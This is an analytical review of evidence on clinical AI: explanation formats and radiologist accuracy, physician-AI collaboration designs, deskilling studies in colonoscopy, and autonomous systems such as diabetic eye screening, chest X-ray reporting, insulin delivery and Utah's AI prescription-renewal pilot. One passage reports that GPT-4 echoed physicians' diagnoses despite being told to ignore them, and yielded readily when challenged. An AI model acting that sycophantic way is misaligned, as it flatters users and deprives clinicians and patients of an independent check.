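LLMs can give written explanations, which ought to be easier to check than pictures. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

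Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The diagnosis alone raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either of those gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their own figures on when radiologists followed the advice suggest a different conclusion.

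| Format of the advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges separate cases with accurate explanations from cases with flawed ones. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning accepted about as much wrong advice as those who saw only its diagnosis. They did better mainly because they accepted more of the right advice, and because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it had to reason in steps.

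Another result suggests that the radiologists were not checking GPT-4's reasoning closely. When it reached the right diagnosis by flawed reasoning, they followed it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when its reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the right answer and not minded how GPT-4 reached it, which would be sensible but would mean they weren't using the explanation to detect errors.

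These figures are based on very few errors. GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four cases, so the 30% comes from 23 radiologists judging those four. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjusting for whether the AI was right. It was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this also excluded many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

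The result for lists is more worrying, because doctors are trained to think in lists of possible diagnoses, and a list seems to guard against fixing on one idea. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so radiologists choose among them and stop considering other diagnoses. A hospital that sets its software to list several diagnoses, hoping to keep doctors open-minded, may instead narrow what they consider.

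Other research also gives reason to be wary of explanations. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI, including in its incorrect recommendations. An LLM's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer, in which case clinicians learn little about the answer by checking them. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so none of the formats made a radiologist working with GPT-4 better than GPT-4 alone.

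### Two opinions side by side

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a system in which the physician and a customised GPT-4 each analyse the case. The software then shows where they agree and disagree and briefly critiques each diagnosis, and the physician can question it before giving a final answer. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, completed as many of six vignettes as they could in an hour. Of the physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 wrote down their own first.

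Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which did not differ significantly from either AI-assisted group.

The vignettes and scoring were the same as in the earlier GPT-4 trial, in which physicians with the model scored well below the model alone and hardly better than physicians without it. The AI alone scored about the same in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the design of the exchange. Their explanation is plausible, and it supports the suspicion that physicians in the earlier trial often didn't get the model's best answer. But physicians in the later trial also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

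Like the heart-sound trial, this one compared people who judged first with people who saw the AI first, and again judging first did not help. Those who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher overall, a difference that could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). They scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. Judging first also took about 90 seconds longer per case among physicians who followed the instructions. Because the AI was usually right, being drawn towards it usually helped, so this trial is weaker evidence about catching errors than the heart-sound trial.

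Among physicians who judged first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they consulted the AI, and fell in 12. That is a much better balance than among Rosbach's pathology experts, who lost slightly more correct answers than they gained. These counts do not show how many good suggestions the physicians rejected.

The researchers also found that the physician's answers anchored the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received the physician's answers beforehand, but in only 3% of those where it had gone first. This happened even though the model had been instructed to disregard the physician's input. LLMs tend to agree with their users, partly because their training rewards answers that people like, and a second opinion that repeats the first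 adds little. The obvious fix is for the software to analyse the case before it receives the physician's view, even if it shows the result later.

One physician objected that a patient the AI had described as feverish had a temperature of only 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold for a fever. The model immediately revised its interpretation. This was useful because the physician was right, but a model that changes its answer this easily might also do so when the physician is mistaken.

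These physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for effective oversight: time to assess the output, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A clinic that adopted the side-by-side design but allowed only two minutes per patient might not get the same result.

### The AI as critic

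Software can also leave the plan to the clinician and only comment on it. AI Consult in Kenya works this way, and so did the LLM that gave feedback to health workers in Kano. Because the clinician's plan comes first, the AI cannot anchor the initial judgement. The plan also stands unless the clinician changes it, so accepting bad advice takes some effort.

Ignoring good advice takes no effort, and officers using the first version of AI Consult ignored most of it, as did the health workers in Kano. An AI critic therefore reduces over-reliance somewhat but adds a good deal of under-reliance. This may be reasonable when the model is unreliable, but it wastes much of the value of a good model.

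A critic also has to read the clinician's plan, so the plan can influence it in the way Everett and colleagues observed. This might help explain why AI Consult let some of the Kenyan officers' most serious mistakes stand, though the researchers did not test this. A critic would be less likely to repeat the clinician's mistake if it first worked out its own plan from the history and examination, then compared it with the clinician's.

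### Letting the AI decide how many people look

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women have no cancer. MASAI, the Swedish trial that Topol described, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also gave the radiologists detection support. Reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that only about one examination in nine went to two radiologists.

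*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. It counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This count matters because finding more cancers at screening would be less impressive if doctors also diagnosed more cancers later.

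| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result only just rules out an unacceptable rise. It does not establish a fall, though ecancer describes a 12% reduction.

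The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating them would harm the women. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, so nobody yet knows how many cancers were of each kind.

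MASAI is still by far the strongest evidence for any of these designs. In the eye-tracking study by Chen's group, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. If that effect were large in routine screening, with a single radiologist reading most examinations, interval cancers should have become clearly more common in MASAI's AI group, but they did not. The trial compared whole ways of working, not individual decisions, so it cannot show how often a radiologist accepted a wrong mark or dismissed a right one.

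MASAI also cannot separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the detection support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with a single radiologist reading each examination and no significant change in recalls. The support alone may therefore account for part of MASAI's gain in detection, while the scoring used to divide the work accounts for the saved labour.

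*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement found more cancers than conventional double reading. It resembles cognitive forcing, except that people settle the disagreement together. In the heart-sound trial, each person decided alone whether to abandon a first judgement. That difference may be important, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

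### Referring only the doubtful cases

A Spanish trial went further than MASAI by letting AI clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist reading them. It included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. Its paired design let researchers compare the AI strategy with standard double reading of the same women's images.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes an AI strategy under which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15% and the number of women recalled for more tests rose by nearly 15%, so about the same share of recalled women turned out to have cancer as before. The strategy also sent more healthy women for tests.

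This is the closest thing so far to a trial of reviewing only the doubtful cases, and the result is encouraging. Radiologists who never see an examination cannot overturn a correct AI decision on it, but they also cannot catch a cancer the AI missed, so the design depends on whether the AI's low scores are reliable.

Data from two versions of one screening product show why that needs watching. The older version, used in MASAI, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. The upgrade made the software better at flagging cancers that radiologists already found, but not the ones they missed. Some of those interval cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, so no software could have flagged them.

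Screening is also unusually well suited to selective referral. The question is the same in every case, the software produces a score, and cancer registries eventually reveal many of the misses. An LLM that proposes diagnoses for patients in a general clinic has none of these advantages. Its doubtful cases are also harder to identify, for the same reason that traffic lights can fail.

The table compares the designs. "Not measured" means that the trial's results don't show whether the design had a benefit, so it could have helped or done harm.

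| Remedy | Effect on accepted errors | Effect on rejected good advice | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI | No reduction, and possibly an increase | Not measured separately | About 60 to 90 seconds more per vignette | Weak to moderate: two small randomised trials, only one with planted errors |
| Traffic light and accuracy figure | Probably a reduction, but not if the rating models share the mistake | Not measured separately; likely to rise if errors are rare | Not measured; little to read, but red lights invite rechecking | Weak to moderate: one randomised trial with 72 physicians |
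| Image-based explanation | No clear change | Little change | Not measured | Moderate: one multicentre vignette study |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Similar to a bare diagnosis | Reduction | About 190 words to read instead of 60 | Weak on errors: one randomised experiment with four wrong cases |
| List of five diagnoses | Increase | No reduction | About 210 words to read instead of 60 | Weak to moderate: the same experiment |
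| Physician and AI compare assessments | Not measured directly; 8% of cases got worse and 36% got better | Not measured | More than ten minutes per vignette in total | Moderate for better scores, weak for catching errors |
| AI as critic of the plan | Probably low, except where the AI endorses an existing mistake | High | Interruptions during the visit | Moderate: field studies in Kenya and Nigeria, without a direct comparison of designs |
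| AI clears low-risk mammograms | No human check on cleared cases | None possible on cleared cases | Saves about two thirds of examinations from reading | Moderate: one paired trial with 31,301 women |
| AI decides between one and two readers | Not measured directly; no unacceptable rise in interval cancers | Not measured directly; more cancers found | Saves 44% of readings | Strong for screening results: one randomised trial with 105,915 women |

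## Loss of clinical skill under long use of AI

Most of these designs still need a clinician who can recognise a wrong answer, but clinicians who routinely use AI may not get the practice that maintains this ability. Deskilling is the loss of a clinical skill through lack of practice while AI does the task. Most clinicians who now review AI output learned their work without AI. If their skill fades, or their successors never acquire it, an advisory system could become less safe over ten years even if the software stayed the same. In their JAMA essay, Emanuel and his co-authors expect this to widen AI's lead over clinicians.

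Suppose an AI is right in 95% of 10,000 cases. If clinicians override 1% of its correct advice and correct 40% of its 500 errors, they spoil 95 decisions and repair 200, so review leaves 105 more decisions right. If their skill fades until they correct only 15% of the errors, they repair 75 but still spoil 95, and the AI would do better alone. Less skilled clinicians would probably also override the AI less often. If they overrode only 0.2% of its correct advice, they would spoil 19 decisions, and review would still gain 56, about half of the original benefit for the same work.

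### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the live video of the bowel. The equipment then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

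The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates get fewer bowel cancers later. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

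The workload rose at almost the same time as AI was introduced. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study grew from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have inspected the bowel faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the introduction, although that difference could be due to chance. Hurry, lower-risk patients, or a loss of attention that the software only partly made up for would each lower detection both with and without AI.

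Patients in the second period were also younger (a median of 59 against 62), which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). But the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for the examination.

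Much of the fall came from the five female endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate of the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. Their earlier rate was unusually high, and unusually high rates tend to come down on their own.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems too short for people with decades of practice to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the software. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials in their reply to letters from critics, including van de Sande,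 Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

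| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. This is good evidence against a large, lasting loss, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall in detection from about 28% to 23%. Their detection also did not improve while they had the AI, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to change their habits. The trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish endoscopists' decline may have been in detecting polyps of that size.

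Another difference between the two studies is that the AI was gone in Norway, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is removed. That would be reassuring about a software failure that lasts for months, but less so about everyday review, where the clinician who has to catch the AI's errors uses it all the time.

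*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed level. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary experience may have hidden some loss of skill.

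*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But the hospital did not assign patients at random, and they may have differed in ways that the matching missed. The finding concerns work with AI, not lost skill, but it means that a steady adenoma detection rate is weak evidence that endoscopists are still finding the dangerous growths.

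### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Doctors who lose a skill can probably refresh it, but trainees who have worked with AI from the start may never have acquired it. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, distinguish this "never-skilling" from deskilling, and both from "mis-skilling", in which the trainee learns something wrong. A before-and-after study cannot detect never-skilling because there is no earlier skill level to compare with, so researchers have to compare people who trained with AI to people who trained without it.

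*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it, and the AI-trained group later did better. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so the difference could easily reflect the individuals rather than their training. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced group showed no clear gain or loss. But those endoscopists did their last phase about 17 months after their first and should have improved in that time anyway, so the flat result might mean they learned less than they would have without AI.

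In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements into three equal groups. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination. One group had no help, another read correct AI explanations, and the third read plausible but misleading ones. According to Solan's *Study* (2026), a news report on the trial, the students without help got 21% right, those with correct explanations 23%, and those with misleading ones 9%. Of the two differences from the group without help, only the 12-point drop was too large to be due to chance.

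Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale. Students who read misleading explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could no longer use their own doubt to judge when to ask for help.

If each question had the usual five options, a score of 21% is about what guessing would give, so these students had almost no knowledge of their own to set against the AI. In the group given misleading explanations, about 64% of all answers were the wrong option that the explanation promoted. It is hard to see why students would follow wrong explanations so readily and gain nothing from right ones, unless the right ones pointed less plainly to an answer. The trial is strong evidence that beginners are easy to mislead, but it does little to show that correct AI explanations are useless to them.

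In a randomised trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than either students without one or the LLM alone. The trial measured what students do with AI available, so it provides little evidence about what they will be able to do without it.

Ong and colleagues compare Teng's trial with a study that followed 372 senior students through 12 months of supervised placements. Students who engaged more with AI later reported better understanding of AI and, in turn, better critical thinking. Supervision may explain the contrast with Teng's students, who worked alone. But the students rated themselves, and Teng's results show that confidence can differ greatly from accuracy. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents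 reading mammograms also changed their confidence more often than their classifications after seeing the AI's output (19.2% of readings versus 9.7%), although reading the image a second time may account for some of these changes.

### The feedback loop

Over-trust and loss of skill could reinforce each other over the long term. Clinicians who get less practice would correct fewer of the AI's errors, so the AI would appear more reliable than it is. They would then defer to it more and practise even less.

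Researchers have measured the first step in losing a skill, which is practising it less. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. In an experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI to help detect polyps. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on precision medicine, describes a related change in which clinicians move from doing a task to monitoring it.

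Findings from Poland and the other two countries differ on whether less practice lowers unaided skill. Under the grading Sánchez uses, a single before-and-after study such as the Polish one counts as a "signal", not a demonstrated effect.

The evidence that less skilled people correct fewer AI errors is indirect. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes an experiment in which wrong LLM explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Xu, one of the researchers, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. This fits the idea that losing skill makes AI errors harder to catch, but a doctor whose skill has faded is still not a layperson.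 The pattern is less clear among doctors, since Gaube and colleagues found that experience did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A direct test would follow the same clinicians for years and measure how many planted errors they catch.

The last steps, in which fewer corrections lead to more deference and still less practice, are conjecture, but they are plausible because people become complacent about systems that seem reliable. A hospital might not notice such a decline, because clinicians would override the software less often, just as they would if it had improved.

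### What hospitals are trying

The most common suggestion is to switch the AI off periodically. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation without AI, and the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, also calls for periodic "AI-off" practice. Nobody seems to have tested this against continuous use. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they still did nearly half of their examinations without it, but detection fell anyway. Detection held up at the Japanese hospital, which kept AI out of half its rooms. If the decline at the Polish centres was real, AI-free days alone are not enough, and endoscopists may also need a reason to stay alert on those days, such as feedback on what they missed.

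Competence is easier to check in colonoscopy than in most fields, because clinics already record detection rates. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This can work for a whole department, but hardly for one person. To reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, an auditor needs about 800 examinations before and 800 after. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 examinations without AI in three months, so one of them would take about six years to complete the second 800.

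In a simulation, an instructor can plant as many AI errors as the test requires instead of waiting for them to occur. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. An instructor can compare the two rankings to see who dropped a correct diagnosis. The exercise measures a student's reliance on AI on one day, and it has not yet been shown that repeating such exercises preserves skill. Cognitive forcing might also keep clinicians in practice, even though it has not reduced the number of AI errors they accept.

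Some hospitals control which AI tools trainees may use. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Such reviews could keep a tool from beginners until they have learned the task without it, but no study has yet compared hospitals that do this with hospitals that do not.

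### Skills that may safely lapse

Some physicians think the worry is exaggerated. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls fearing that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar case for "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter.

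This is a fair point about skills that a better method has made unnecessary. Few patients would benefit if doctors read every scan without software just to stay in practice. But surgeons still convert some keyhole operations to open ones, so some of them must be able to perform open surgery. Ong and colleagues add that comparisons with the pocket calculator are imperfect, because AI is moving into judgement and communication, which are central to a clinician's expertise.

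The argument also gives little support to advisory AI. When keyhole surgery replaced open surgery, nobody relied on the older method to check the results of the new one. But a clinician who reviews an AI's diagnoses needs much the same skill that the AI takes over. Clinicians can therefore let the skill lapse only if the AI is so reliable that their approval of each case adds little.

Van de Sande and colleagues accept that hospitals must preserve whatever people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". An emergency department must keep treating heart attacks and sepsis during a network failure, so its staff need to recognise both unaided. Clinicians also need to be able to take a history and examine a patient, because an AI given a wrong account of the symptoms may produce advice that is sensible for that account but wrong for the patient. And some people must remain good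 enough at the task the software performs to notice when it starts to fail.

Not every clinician needs to maintain all of these skills fully. A hospital could have a small group of radiologists regularly practice without AI and let the others rely on it, if the group were large enough to cover nights and holidays. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the *Newsweek* meeting where Chehade also spoke that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", which suggests that few hospitals do this.

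## Clinical AI that already acts without approval of each case

Some medical software already screens eyes, reports chest X-rays and adjusts insulin without a clinician approving each case. Because no clinician checks every case for mistakes, designers and regulators restrict what the software may do and decide in advance which cases it must pass to a person. Utah has authorised at least four companies to test systems meant to prescribe without case-by-case approval.

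### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph each eye twice. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, advises another screening in 12 months if it does not, or reports that the photographs are too poor to use. It does not look for other eye diseases or recommend treatment. People who already have retinopathy, or symptoms such as blurred vision, should see a specialist instead.

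Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Its sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% exceeded the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5%. It could give a result for 96% of participants, so about one in 25 would still have needed a specialist because their photographs were unusable.

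The software misses one patient in eight, but the disease usually progresses slowly, and a patient it wrongly clears should be screened again a year later. A false alarm results in an unnecessary appointment. Neither error leads directly to a drug or an operation.

The larger benefit may be that more people get examined. In a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), known as ACCESS, 164 young people with diabetes either had the AI examination during a clinic visit or received a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the others. But a referral protects patients only if they see the specialist, and just 16 of the 25 people the AI flagged did so.

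### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It checks an adult's X-ray for a long list of abnormalities and issues a normal report if it is highly confident that there are none. It passes every other X-ray to a radiologist, so it never reports an abnormality on its own.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had judged 1,100 of them abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink marked 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist to read, including 616 of the 617 with a critical finding. It also marked 309 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have saved radiologists fewer than one reading in ten.

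ChestLink's automatic "normal" reports were less reliable than its 99.1% sensitivity might suggest. Of the 130 X-rays it cleared, ten were abnormal, or about one in 13. Most patients in that study had abnormal X-rays, however, so that share would probably be much lower in a clinic where most X-rays are normal.

The hospitals' own radiology reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal cases, and in 93.5% of the critical ones. Radiologists often leave out old or trivial findings on purpose, so the 72% figure exaggerates their errors, but compared with their 93.5% on critical cases, ChestLink seems to be a safe filter. The study used old images and changed nobody's care, so it can't show whether doctors who received an automatic normal report would have stopped looking for the cause of a patient's symptoms.

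### Insulin doses

Automated insulin delivery gives software much more freedom to act. A sensor under the skin of a person with type 1 diabetes measures glucose every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. A clinician could not feasibly approve the response to each of the 288 readings a day.

One widely used system, Control-IQ, predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead. It reduces or stops background insulin if the predicted level is too low and increases it if the predicted level is too high. It can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour and at 60% of the calculated amount. The clinician chooses the starting settings, and the patient still has to enter meals. If the sensor stops working, the pump returns to its preset rate and alerts the patient.

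In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) compared this system with a sensor and an ordinary pump in 168 people. The share of time glucose spent in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and remained at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin, after the insulin tubing failed, a fault that an algorithm can't correct by ordering more insulin.

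Patients had always chosen most of these doses themselves, so the software took over few decisions that doctors used to approve. That may be one reason it caused less dispute among doctors than automated prescribing has.

The voice-based AI for type 2 diabetes took over a task that usually involves a clinician. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave 16 patients a smart speaker that asked daily about their fasting blood sugar and insulin use. It then told them what dose to take, following a plan their clinician set, with separate instructions for dangerously high or low readings. Another 16 patients kept a log and adjusted their doses with their clinic in the usual way.

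Patients in the AI group reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while at least half of the other group had not reached theirs when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 13 of the 16 patients with the AI had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 without it.

With 32 patients, the trial was too small to detect uncommon harms. It also compared an assistant that spoke to patients every day with clinics that did so much less often. A nurse who phoned every morning with the same plan might have done equally well, although few clinics can afford that. The trial is therefore better evidence for frequent adjustment than for machine judgement.

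### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular state rules for one company, usually for 12 months, while the state gathers evidence about its product. Doctronic, which runs an online AI health assistant, got such an arrangement for prescription renewals. Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026), and the state announced it in January 2026. The service had been running since mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

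A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs, for a more recent prescription. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due.

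If the answers fit its guidelines, the software can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 entries, from vitamin E and antihistamines to statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and diabetes tablets. It also included blood thinners, oral steroids and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, but excluded controlled substances and injectable drugs.

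The software must refer the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if the patient may be having complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. But when the software can't read the label or match the name, under the agreement it offers the patient an email address for technical support, which is a poor way to reach a human for someone who has run out of blood-pressure tablets.

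The agreement sets three stages of review:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, advancing all of them would take at least 2,250 prescriptions. A class could still qualify mainly on its most common drugs.

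Doctronic has been slow to reach the stage that makes the pilot novel. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first stage, with a physician approving every renewal. It was therefore working at level A2, although its design allows for A3. The original term ran until October 2026, and the state says continuing beyond it requires a new decision.

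### The medical board asks for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Like Public Citizen, they argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for each refill. They wrote that a patient who keeps getting refills without reassessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

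The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. They promised to share data with the board and consult it on future proposals. They also said that the board's role was advisory and that letters like the one it had sent should come out of public meetings.

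Physician approval is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but not to the board's main objection, because the pilot is meant to test whether that approval can be removed. If every refill needs a clinician's reassessment, good results in the first stage would not justify the second.

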